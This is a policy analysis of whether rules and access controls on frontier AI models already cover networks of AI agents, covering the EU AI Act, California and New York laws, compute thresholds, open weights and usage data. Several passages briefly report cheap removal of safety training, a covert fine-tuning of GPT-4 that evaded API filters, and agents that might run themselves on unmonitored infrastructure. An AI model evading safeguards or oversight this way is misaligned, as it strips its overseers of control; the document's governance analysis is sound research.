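# Does oversight of frontier models already cover what agent networks can do?

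## What is the disagreement, and what would each side have to show?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to pursue a goal it has been given, acting over several steps. An agent network is a group of agents that pass tasks, messages or results to one another, whether or not one operator runs them all. Much of the law and safety practice for advanced AI applies to the underlying models, especially frontier models, which are the most capable general models at a given date. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts duties on providers of these models, and newer statutes in California and New York put duties on large developers. The developers also test and monitor their models, and they control who may use them through a programming interface (API) and for what, and can withdraw access. Frontier-model oversight means these legal duties and company practices together.

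The coverage view is that oversight of frontier models already covers what agent networks can do, because the networks depend on a few frontier models, and rules on those models and control of access to them are enough. The independence view is that agent networks can become dangerously capable without using any regulated provider. The argument for it rests on capable open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer), distillation (training one model on another's outputs), and the low cost of software that coordinates many agents.

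### One task, four agents

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. The European Commission's guidance, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, notes that the Act does not define it and that people sometimes reserve "agentic AI" for configurations of several agents. There is more agreement on how agents are built. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes current agents as powerful foundation models with additions for reasoning, memory and tool use. Those additions are the scaffold, which is the code, prompts and tools around a model that turn it into an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 products, required among other things that an agent reliably make at least three tool calls on its own from a high-level instruction.

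*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, gives an example of a network of agents producing a financial analysis of a company. Agent A is the orchestrator, the program or model that splits a task, assigns the parts and puts the results together. It sends Agent B to search for market news and corporate filings. Agent C, which specialises in parsing documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can execute code, runs a trend analysis on those figures. Agent A then assembles the results into a summary. In the paper's example, no agent could produce the analysis alone.

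The example leaves open which models the four agents run on, and the dispute depends on that. All four might be the same frontier model, called through one company's API with four sets of instructions and tools, in which case that company has every step in its logs. Or A might run on a frontier model while C runs on a small open-weight model on the operator's machine. The frontier provider would then handle the plan and the summary but not the parsing. Or all four might run on downloaded models, in which case no model provider handles any of the steps.

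Builders have ordinary reasons to mix models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists specialisation, parallel work and mutual checking among the motives for using several agents, and notes that different sub-tasks can benefit from different base models. The financial example is only an illustration and includes no measurements. B, C and D differ mostly in their tools, and a single agent with search, a document parser and a code interpreter might write the same report alone. It would take experiments to determine whether a network of weaker agents gains an ability that its best member lacks even when given the same tools.

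### The patchwork hypothesis

Tomašev and colleagues use the example to support a larger conjecture. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a general-purpose system that can perform any task humans can routinely perform. Most safety research assumes that AGI would arrive as a single system from a single institution. Their patchwork AGI hypothesis is that general ability may first appear in a group of agents, none of which has it alone. The agents route every task to the member with the best skill or the right tools, break up tasks that none of them can do whole, and might buy missing skills from one another. Shared communication standards, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, make these connections easier. A better orchestrator could suddenly raise the ability of the whole network, and Tomašev and colleagues do not rule out a similar jump without a central orchestrator.

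If they are right, tests on individual models could miss the event. The paper proposes looking instead for a network that routinely solves tasks none of its agents can solve alone, across a broad enough range of fields. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Position* that systems of collaborating agents are a foreseeable path to AGI, and point out that no single model leads on every benchmark.

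The economic half of the argument is about price. Tomašev and colleagues write that a frontier model is a one-size-fits-all product that costs too much for the great majority of tasks, so businesses often settle for a cheaper model that is good enough. Even if frontier models became much cheaper, specialised ones might still undercut them slightly. Demand therefore encourages developers to build many inexpensive specialists and the routing software that picks among them. This partly supports the independence view, since cheap specialists are easier to build outside the few frontier companies. But the argument is about ordinary work. Somebody who wants a network to carry out a serious cyberattack can afford frontier prices for the two or three steps that need a frontier model, and a network that is 95% cheap specialists may still be useless without that model.

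The same paper also gives some support to the coverage view. Among the advantages of digital agents over human organisations, it notes that they "may be copies or instances of a single base model", which would reduce conflicts of aim within the group. A network of a thousand copies has one model provider, and a safeguard in that model is in every copy. *AGIs as collectives* (Ngo, 2020) expected strong incentives to copy a single trained AGI many times and to connect the copies so that they could share what they learned. It distinguishes such a group from Comprehensive AI Services, Eric Drexler's picture of many separate systems, each limited to particular tasks. Roughly, the coverage view fits a future of copies and the independence view fits a future of separate services.

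One premise of the hypothesis is now dated. Tomašev and colleagues say that single agents cannot finish long tasks, citing time horizons below three hours for most models on software work. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, which developed the measure, put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026). Networks may still do more than their members can individually, but the members have become much more capable, and the most capable are frontier models. Tomašev and colleagues also say that their framework concerns future large-scale networks, not the present ecosystem.

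### Four conditions

For the coverage view to be true, four things have to hold.

1. Reach: the models that matter have providers whom rules bind.
2. Dependence: the network's dangerous ability comes from those models.
3. Sight: the provider can foresee or notice what the network does.
4. No substitute: a network that the provider refuses cannot soon replace the model.

"Dangerous" needs a definition, because otherwise any botched office task would count against the view. The Code of Practice that accompanies the AI Act offers a reasonable definition. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the Code lists four risks that providers of the most capable models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

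The coverage view needs all four conditions to hold, so moderate doubts about each one add up. Someone who gave each condition an 80% chance and treated them as independent would put the chance that all four hold at about 41%. The conditions are related, though, because a single strong open-weight model could undo Reach, Dependence and No substitute together. That correlation raises the joint probability above 41%, but the view is still demanding.

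The independence view is right if any one of the conditions fails, but how independent a network is depends on which one. If Reach, Dependence or No substitute fails, a network can do without a regulated provider. If only Sight fails, oversight misses the network, but the network is not fully independent, because it still rents its model from a regulated company that could cut it off if someone else reported it.

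Each condition calls for different evidence. Reach would fail if a sufficiently capable model had no bound provider. This might be an open-weight model on private hardware, or a sub-threshold model, one trained with less computation than the amount at which a law's frontier duties begin. Lawyers most often describe a slightly different gap. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* warns companies that a model provider's compliance work does not cover an agent they build on the model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) goes further and says that when an agent chains systems from several providers, the chain as a whole has no provider in the Act's sense, and nobody has to assess the combination. A defender of the coverage view can grant both points and reply that a chain of safe models is itself safe.

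To test whether a dangerous ability depends on a frontier model, an experimenter would keep the scaffold and the number of agents fixed, replace the frontier model with weaker ones, and see whether the ability disappears. Usage data are weaker evidence, because they show which models agents run on, not which models they need. Those data do somewhat support the coverage view. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 products they studied rely on three model families, GPT, Claude and Gemini. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a proposal for tracing agents to their operators, malicious operators rent models through vendors' APIs for the same reasons as everyone else: easy access and the best available capabilities. But the paper's vendors include companies such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI that serve open models, and an account with one of those ties an agent to a customer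 without tying it to a frontier developer.

A model provider might foresee a dangerous agent network before releasing a model, or notice one while the model is in use. Noticing is easier when the model is rented, because each call passes through the provider, which logs it against an account. But those logs cover only the provider's own service. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) observes that when different people and organisations control the agents in a system, there may be no party with access to its overall state. Foresight is also limited. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that providers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once a model is inside a particular agent, with particular tools, in a particular environment. For the view that model oversight already covers agent networks to hold, a provider needs to see only enough to catch a dangerous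 network before the harm occurs.

The No substitute condition holds only for as long as the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Distillation may shorten this lag. A lag of two years might give software companies time to repair the flaws that a new model can find, but two months probably would not. Where Dependence and No substitute both hold, the frontier model is a hub, a component that much of the network depends on and that its operator cannot readily replace. Refusing access to the model then stops the network.

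### Who holds which view

Oversight of frontier models may be necessary without being enough. Most of the writing that seems to favour the coverage view argues only that it is necessary. Gardhouse and colleagues, for example, think that some risks from agents are best handled in the model, because building a safeguard against prohibited content into the model once is more reliable than asking every agent builder to add it. But they also write that risk management for agents "cannot be completed entirely upstream".

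Outright arguments that existing oversight is sufficient are hard to find. The European Commission comes closest, stating in its guidance that the AI Act's definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose model "are sufficient to cover AI agents". *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky had asked for clarification, warning that the definition might not capture agents' autonomous actions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, answered in April 2026 that the Act covers agents mainly through its rules on general-purpose systems, while the Commission's AI Office was still assessing the new risks (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*). By June she held that the Act needs no update for agents, according to Axios' *5 takeaways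 from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026).

"Cover" in these statements means that the law applies, not that it prevents the harm. The guidance describes the Commission's thinking on agents as "only preliminary". The Commission counts rules on AI systems as well as rules on models towards this coverage, and the extra requirements for high-risk systems begin only in December 2027 and August 2028. So even Virkkunen is not claiming that duties on frontier developers are enough by themselves.

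The sharpest version of the coverage view comes from its opponents. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue that rules centred on models lose force as more capability comes from outside the base model. Under "Alternative Views", they present the objection that the model remains the key point of leverage, because the base model still limits what scaffolds and extra computation can achieve and the well-known demonstrations used frontier or near-frontier models. They answer that as widely available models improve, more people can reach dangerous outcomes, even if frontier models still set the upper limit. As they present it, this objection is weaker than the claim that model oversight is sufficient. They propose that model-level governance be "complemented rather than replaced".

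Other writers prefer to place duties upstream for different reasons. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) summarised the case for model-based regulation, which is that it concentrates the burden of compliance on developers and leaves users free to deploy AI as they see fit. The same essay found serious objections both to that approach and to regulating uses. Leicht, in *AI Is Not A Product*, wants frontier policy to target inputs and the organisations that build models. A person could accept either argument and still want rules for agent networks.

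No one defends the independence view in its pure form. Tomašev and colleagues, whose hypothesis it borrows, do not claim that networks will escape regulated providers, and they want safeguards for networks alongside safeguards for each agent. They suggest that a network could be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can observe transactions between agents more readily than the inner workings of one model. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, likewise pairs a register of frontier models with a separate system for registering and identifying agents. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, point out that the Code of Practice does not settle whether model providers bear any responsibility for harms that emerge only from interactions between agents, where no single output is harmful.

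The nearest thing to a case of fully independent agents is a warning about future attacks. Investigators eventually traced the agents behind the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to OpenAI. AI Frontiers warns that later attacks may be harder to trace, because an operator could hide its tracks, or agents with no human principal could try to run themselves on poorly monitored infrastructure. An operator hiding its tracks would be a failure of Sight. Agents that run themselves might have no provider left to refuse them, but only if a capable enough model can run on that infrastructure without its developer.

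## Which models and developers do the rules and access controls reach?

Reach holds only if rules bind a provider of every model that could give an agent network a dangerous ability. The EU's AI Act comes closest, because it applies to open-weight models and to developers based outside Europe. But it leaves out most models below a compute threshold and almost everyone who modifies somebody else's model. California's law has a higher threshold and requires less. Even when a law binds the developer of an open-weight model, it may not give anyone a way to stop people from using the model.

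### Two ways into the European rules

The Act puts its heavier duties on a subset of general-purpose models. A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps of training) and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. Providers of general-purpose models mostly have to produce paperwork, such as technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

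The duties that matter for dangerous networks apply only to models "with systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of these models must test them adversarially, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against theft and misuse.

Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model enters this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the figure for an ordinary general-purpose model. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation that became applicable on 27 July 2026 according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), kept the threshold. It may still change. An internal Commission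 note, described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and gave work on the criteria for systemic risk a lower priority than before.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will, which can be before training ends. It may contest the presumption by arguing that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Safeguards do not take a model out of the class, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing the risk. That seems right for a model whose safeguards somebody else might remove.

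The definition of high-impact capabilities has a less obvious weakness. It covers capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and the European Commission expects this threshold to rise as models improve. A provider could therefore argue that a model which counted as high-impact in one year no longer does two years later. But an agent network that can break into a hospital's computers remains dangerous after better models appear, except to the extent that defenders have used those models to fix the hospital's software. Because the legal test compares models with one another, it does not provide the test of what they can do that the coverage view needs.

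### Designating a smaller model

Under the Act, the European Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold but turns out to be dangerous, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria in Annex XIII, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the computation used, and the kinds of input and output. The Commission adds that, for the models underneath agents, autonomy or tool use "can be decisive". So it could designate a modest model because it works unusually well as an agent, and the 10^25 figure is legally only a default.

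A designated provider's duties may begin late, because they start when the Commission informs it of the decision, and the Commission first needs evidence that the model is equivalent to the most advanced ones. A late decision still helps with a closed model, because the provider can add safeguards to the copy that everyone uses. With an open-weight model, people may have been downloading it for months by then, and the provider can't add safeguards to their copies.

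The rules for counting compute make such cases more likely. Developers must generally count all compute that contributes to a model's abilities, including the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, but the guidelines exclude the compute used to train a parent model in distillation. Suppose a developer uses 10^24 FLOP to train a student model on the outputs of a teacher that took 10^26 FLOP to train. The student's total is 10^24 FLOP plus the compute used to generate the data, which probably keeps it below the threshold for the presumption. How much of the teacher's ability the student inherits is disputed, but being below the threshold is only weak evidence that a model has limited abilities.

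### Open weights and foreign developers

Under the Act, a developer becomes a provider, wherever it is based, when it first makes a general-purpose model available on the EU market, whether through an API, as a download or inside an app. If the developer uploads the model to an online repository, the developer is still the provider, not the repository. A developer can avoid this status by clearly and unequivocally excluding the EU market. If another company then builds the model into a product sold there, that company becomes the model's provider.

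Providers of models with systemic risk get no exemptions for publishing the weights. Providers of other free and open-source models do not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give documentation to companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary. Even a model commonly called open does not qualify for these exemptions if its licence forbids commercial use or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users, or if its developer charges for access.

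Exempting small open models from paperwork is reasonable if the aim is to encourage research. But if an open model below the threshold from outside Europe proves dangerous, the Commission may need to contact a developer that has no representative in the Union, and it may have no technical file to read.

Providers that placed a general-purpose model on the market before 2 August 2025 have longer to comply, until 2 August 2027. At the end of 2026, an open-weight model from early 2025 can therefore be above the threshold while its provider does not yet have to comply.

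The definition of a provider also depends on supply "in the course of a commercial activity". Someone who downloads a model, alters it and runs it at home to attack a company has not supplied it to anyone in the usual sense. The definition might still cover them, because the Commission counts some internal uses that affect people's rights as placing a model on the market. Even then, a fine for failing to evaluate the model would not deter someone planning a serious crime.

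### When a modified copy gets a new provider

Most agent networks use models that their operators have fine-tuned (trained a little further on selected data) or supplemented with prompts, tools and orchestration. Whether any of these changes makes an operator a new provider depends mainly on a single fraction.

The European Commission considers that anyone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change. If the modifier cannot determine or estimate the original figure, the threshold is instead a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for others. Anyone whose modification of a systemic-risk model exceeds the threshold takes on the systemic-risk duties,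 including notification.

If a model was trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, a modifier who knows that figure would have to use more than 2 × 10^25 FLOP on changing it to cross the threshold. That is twice the amount that makes a new model presumptively high-impact. Dangerous changes take far less compute. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites several experiments that removed a model's safety training at low cost while largely preserving its abilities. It also cites evidence that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can weaken safeguards by accident. Davidson and colleagues (2023), also cited there, studied improvements made after training and found that most raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. If cost tracks compute, that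 is under 6 × 10^23 FLOP in this example, less than a thirtieth of the threshold.

The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach the threshold, calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking", and says that it may change its approach. In the FAQ, it presents the high threshold as an advantage because it spares the great majority of developers who build on existing models. This is reasonable, since thousands of small companies fine-tune models for customer service, and regulators would learn very little from systemic-risk assessments by all of them. But the threshold is a fraction of compute, and developers can remove a safeguard with very little compute.

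The arithmetic also leaves a gap just below the main threshold. Suppose one company trains an open model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another trains it further with 2 × 10^24. The finished model has used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in total, more than the presumption requires. But the second company added only 22% of the original compute, so under the indicative test it has not become a provider, and the first company's own model stayed below the threshold. If the first company had done the extra training itself, the Commission would have treated both runs as part of the same model's lifecycle, and the duties would have applied. The Commission could close this gap in a particular instance, because the test is only indicative and it judges case by case. The guidelines are also not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

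For agent networks, the fraction's most important omission is anything built without training compute, such as an orchestrator, a set of tools or a protocol for passing messages. Someone can turn a model into a thousand coordinated agents without using any compute that counts towards the third. So under the compute test, building a network never makes the builder a provider of the model, however much the network can do.

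The builder may still be the provider of an AI *system*, which the Act regulates separately. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, linked systems, including agents that coordinate their actions, would be assessed as a whole under the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, so that nobody can avoid the rules by splitting a system into parts. This partly answers the worry that a chain of agents has no provider, but only where the linked actions serve a purpose that the Act lists as high-risk, such as influencing decisions about individuals. Somebody who builds a network for cyberattacks is unlikely to check whether the Act classes it as high-risk.

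### What the Code of Practice asks providers to test

If duties stay with the original developer, it matters a lot whether the developer must test the model as people will use it. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how providers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show compliance another way, such as by comparing its own measures with those in the Code, and can expect more questions from the Commission.

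The Code covers agents. The European Commission points to provisions on a model's autonomous capabilities and agentic use, including the part of Appendix 3 on drawing out a model's abilities during testing. In that part, signatories commit to testing the model with the scaffolding and tools it will have in its expected use, and to matching the skill of the people who might misuse it. A provider that tests the model only as a chatbot without tools is not following the Code if customers will give the model a browser and a code interpreter.

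The rules are less definite about other agents. *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a policy brief from Mila, the Montreal research institute, notes that models' tendencies to collude and miscoordinate are listed for evaluation, and that the mitigations include techniques for safe ecosystems of agents. A signatory therefore has to consider groups of agents, but does not necessarily have to build a network and measure what it can do. A provider could look for collusion between a few copies of its own model and learn nothing about a network in which that model writes the plan and three open-weight models from other developers carry it out.

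In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg conclude more broadly from such cases that oversight should shift towards the orchestration layer, because interactions between agents bring new risks of misalignment. If they are right, even a perfectly enforced Code would address some risks at the wrong level. The European Commission has at least started to look at agents, and reports that a recent call for tenders on technical help with AI safety includes a separate lot for evaluating their safety and security.

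### American thresholds

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP is therefore presumed to carry systemic risk in Europe but is not a frontier model under SB 53.

The law also sorts developers by revenue. Anyone who trains a model above the threshold is a frontier developer, and must publish a transparency report when deploying the model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Only a large frontier developer, with more than $500 million in annual revenue together with its affiliates, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Open-weight models are covered, because deployment includes making a model available for others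 to modify or copy. The law has no separate clause for distilled models, so a small model distilled from a frontier model is covered only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 tried to address distillation by also counting as a frontier model any model distilled from one, if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law, so the June wording may not match what binds developers now. A clause of this kind is still useful because it tracks abilities passed from one model to another, which a compute threshold cannot do, although a regulator would have to find out which model was distilled from which.

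Neither the Californian law nor the early New York bill would have made someone a frontier developer merely for connecting agents into a network. California's definition depends on the computing power a person has used, or intends to use, to train a frontier model. The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 adds voluntary commitments for the companies that signed it. Such an accord can improve practice inside the leading companies, but the doubt about who is covered mostly concerns developers outside that group.

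### Access controls as private rules

For a closed model, the most direct limits come from the provider's own terms. Williams and colleagues found that many developers already claim to monitor how customers use their models, cap the rate of fine-tuning, and forbid attempts to bypass safety features. If a customer breaks the terms, the provider can revoke the customer's API key. Every agent that relies on that key then stops working, including any the provider did not know belonged to the same network.

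Identity checks link an account to a name. Since 2025 OpenAI has asked organisations to verify themselves with a government-issued ID before they can use some of its most advanced models through the API. Such checks also let a provider give a verified security company help that it refuses to the general public, and they make it harder for a suspended user to return under a new name. They reveal little about a customer's purpose, though, because a criminal with a plausible company and a valid passport would pass.

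Customers can sometimes defeat these controls. In one experiment that Williams and colleagues cite, researchers covertly fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4 through its API to act on harmful instructions, evading both the inspection of their training data and the filters on inputs and outputs. OpenAI could still have closed the account once it found out. For the coverage view, the main advantage of a closed model is that the provider can quickly repair a failed control for every user at once.

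However, a company sets these rules itself and can relax them. They also cover only the use of its own service. Terms of use can forbid people who download a model's weights from removing safeguards, but the developer can't revoke their access to the model.

### Duties upstream first

Williams and colleagues argue that oversight should start with the original developers, but they admit that this will not be enough. They call anyone who modifies another actor's model a downstream developer, and they count scaffolding as modification. Scaffolding can structure the flow of information between several instances of a model or between different models, so someone who builds an agent network is a downstream developer by their definition, even without training anything.

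Their reasons for regulating the original developers first are practical. These developers are few and well resourced, and they have the access needed to test and change a model. Downstream developers range from individuals to multinationals. The Hugging Face Hub reportedly held over 900,000 models by early 2025, many of them apparently modified versions of others, and the number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service grew from over 1,000 to over 18,000 during 2023. A regulator could not supervise them all. Compliance costs would fall hardest on the smallest, and many developers might ignore the rules if they thought enforcement unlikely. Some would be unable to comply because they cannot see enough of the underlying model to judge the effects of their changes.

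Williams and colleagues recommend that upstream rules account for modification. A developer would have to work out which changes could raise risk to an unacceptable level and guard against them where feasible. It might screen customers before letting them fine-tune the model, or watch for training data about chemical weapons. It might also assume that somebody will make the model more capable after release, and leave a safety margin in its assessments.

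They acknowledge several drawbacks. Developers who are responsible for their customers' changes may forbid useful ones, or keep chat logs for so long that they violate users' privacy. If the rules bound only the parent company, it could move risky fine-tuning to a subsidiary. Nobody can predict every modification. They also write that many of the upstream duties "would be impractical for open models". For agent networks, this last objection matters most.

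They would add duties for downstream developers if monitoring showed that modified models were causing enough harm despite voluntary guidance and upstream rules. Even then, the duties would apply only if the original model was already regulated and the downstream developer either had knowingly altered the model's safeguards in a significant way or had other reasons to believe that its change could create unacceptable risk. Those reasons could include a warning from the original developer, a large gain on tasks used in high-risk fields, or heavy use of compute. For compute, they suggest an initial threshold as high as 10% of the one that brings original models into scope. Under the AI Act that would be 10^24 FLOP, a twentieth of the 2 × 10^25 FLOP needed to modify the model in the earlier example.

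Developers in scope would register, describe the modified model and its intended use, and show either that the risk was still acceptable or that they had reduced it. This is a better test than the Commission's fraction because it would cover somebody who strips the safeguards from a frontier model for a few hundred dollars. It would also cover an agent builder whose scaffold makes a regulated model much better at cyberattacks, if the builder had reason to know it would.

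The downstream duties that Williams and colleagues describe would not cover a network made entirely of models below the threshold. This limit is deliberate, because the duties are meant to reinforce the upstream regime, not extend it to new models. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a less advanced model could in theory pose unacceptable risks if somebody improved it enough. They also found verifiable cases of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce" as of early 2025, which is a reasonable argument for waiting. But if the independence view is right about small models, the exclusion of these networks is the main gap.

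### Binding a developer and withdrawing a model

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and request measures including its recall from the market. It can also fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, expects these to intensify, and would use its formal powers if they are not enough.

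These powers can have a practical effect on a company that sells access to a closed model, because the company has revenue to lose and can change or switch off the model. If an open-weight model were recalled, its developer could take down the official copy and stop publishing new versions, but copies already on other people's machines would keep working. A network operator who holds one might not learn of the recall.

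This makes the duties before release much more important for open-weight models than for closed ones. A developer that tests properly might decide not to publish the weights, and that would limit every later network. If it publishes them and is wrong, a fine can punish the mistake and discourage the next one, but it cannot get the weights back.

The table shows how the rules apply to four kinds of model. "Withdraw" means making the model unusable for someone who already has access to it.

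| Case | Duties under the EU AI Act | Duties under California's SB 53 | Can anyone still withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed frontier model | Systemic-risk duties, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26: transparency and incident reports, plus a risk framework if revenue exceeds $500 million | Yes. The provider can close accounts or switch the model off, and the Commission can request a recall |
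| Open-weight model above the threshold | The same, with no open-source exemption | The same, if above 10^26 | Only in part. The developer can stop supplying it, but downloaded copies keep working |
| Open-weight model below the threshold | Copyright policy and training summary, and documentation unless exempt; systemic-risk duties only if the Commission designates it | None | Only in part, as above, and a later designation does not change this |
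| Modified copy | New provider duties usually only if the change used more than a third of the original training compute | None for the modifier, unless its own training passes 10^26 | Yes, if the copy runs on the original provider's service; no, if it runs on downloaded weights |

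## Which models do working agents run on?

Most finished agent products run on closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. But on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models from different companies, Chinese models now process more than half of the text, and many of those models are open-weight. Both findings can be true because the first counts products and the second counts text, at different dates. Neither figure measures what each model does inside a network that mixes several, and the view that oversight of frontier models already covers agent networks depends on that.

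### Products and their builders

Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agent products they studied rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini, but this result depends on how they selected the products. They screened 95 candidates, with a cutoff date of 31 December 2025. An agent had to be open to the public, general-purpose and usable without software engineering skills. It also had to attract heavy public interest or come from a prominent developer, such as one worth at least $1 billion or a member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

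These rules suit a survey of influential products, but they favour large companies and the models those companies buy. They exclude agents that companies use only internally and development frameworks for building a network from parts. Each product counts once, however many people use it. Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and developers' replies and ran no tests, so they could have missed cases where a product sends some of its work to a cheaper, undisclosed model.

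"Nearly all" is also a little imprecise. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, five of the 30 agents come from Chinese companies, and Chinese developers run their own models. A product's name also doesn't always show where its model came from. Fortune (2026) reported that the coding startup Cursor used Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to help build its Composer 2 agent.

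Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that build agents and surveyed 306 practitioners for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026). Of the practitioners, 86 described an agent in production or in a pilot. Seventeen of the 20 teams used closed models, and ten named Claude or OpenAI's models. The three teams that used open models did so for reasons such as a volume of work that would have cost too much on a closed model, or rules against sharing sensitive data. One of them fine-tuned a model to maintain infrastructure and ran it on GPUs the company already owned.

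Seventeen out of 20 is 85%, but even if the sample were random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 95%. The sample was not random, because the researchers started with contacts at large technology companies and expanded from there. Most of the teams were in the Americas. Pan and colleagues advise against reading the results as fixed estimates of prevalence.

The teams said their engineers tried the strongest models they could get and picked whichever did best on their task. The running cost barely mattered compared with the pay of the doctors or senior engineers who would otherwise do the work. People who choose this way will often end up with a more capable model than the task requires. So the 17 teams are good evidence that builders prefer closed models, mostly frontier ones, but only weak evidence that they need them. The agents also had fairly limited autonomy,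 and 68% of those in the survey took at most ten steps before a human intervened.

In the same survey, 59% of deployed agents combined several models. The interviewed teams had varied reasons. Some wanted to save money on easy subtasks. Others paired a language model with a speech generator, or a chemistry model with a general one. One team kept an old model running beside its replacement because upgrades can break an agent's workflow. Not all of these combinations are the kind of mixing that the independence view expects. A voice assistant with a separate speech model, for example, is hardly a network of agents.

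### Tokens through a router

A router's logs cover only the requests that developers send through it. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, concentrating on the 13 months to November 2025. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes, and a million of them come to about 750,000 English words. The researchers, who worked at OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, could not read the prompts or the answers. For each request, they could see the model, the number of tokens in and out, the timing and whether it used tools. They located customers by billing address.

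Closed models still handled most of the tokens, but open-weight models had reached about a third by late 2025. Chinese open-weight models averaged 13% over the year. Their weekly share rose from as little as 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks.

The shift went much further in 2026. Quartz (2026) relayed CNBC's figures on the models that US companies use through OpenRouter. Later figures, also for OpenRouter traffic, appear in Fortune (2026), The Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026), Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* and Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

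| Period | Whose usage | Unit | Chinese models' share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | US companies | Tokens | 4.5% | Quartz, from CNBC |
| Every week from 8 February to early July 2026 | US companies | Tokens | Over 30%, with a peak of 46% | Quartz, from CNBC |
| Mid-July 2026 | US companies | Tokens | 58% | Fortune |
| 5–11 October 2026 | All users | Requests | 48% | The Dong-A Ilbo |
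| 5–11 October 2026 | All users | Tokens | At least 50% | Global Times |
| Week to 22 November 2026 | All users | Tokens | At least 53% | Yicai Global |

The last two rows are minimums, because the national totals appear to cover only the nine most-used models. In the November week, OpenRouter processed 210 trillion tokens. Within the top nine, six Chinese models accounted for 111 trillion, almost six times the 19 trillion for the three American models. The other 80 trillion went to models outside the top nine, so the American share of all tokens could be anywhere from 9% to 47%.

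Judging by the October figures, it is probably well above the minimum. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together received 40.3% of requests that week, although the American models in the top nine processed only 11% of the tokens. American models lower down the ranking probably explain part of the gap. Developers may also be sending longer jobs to Chinese models.

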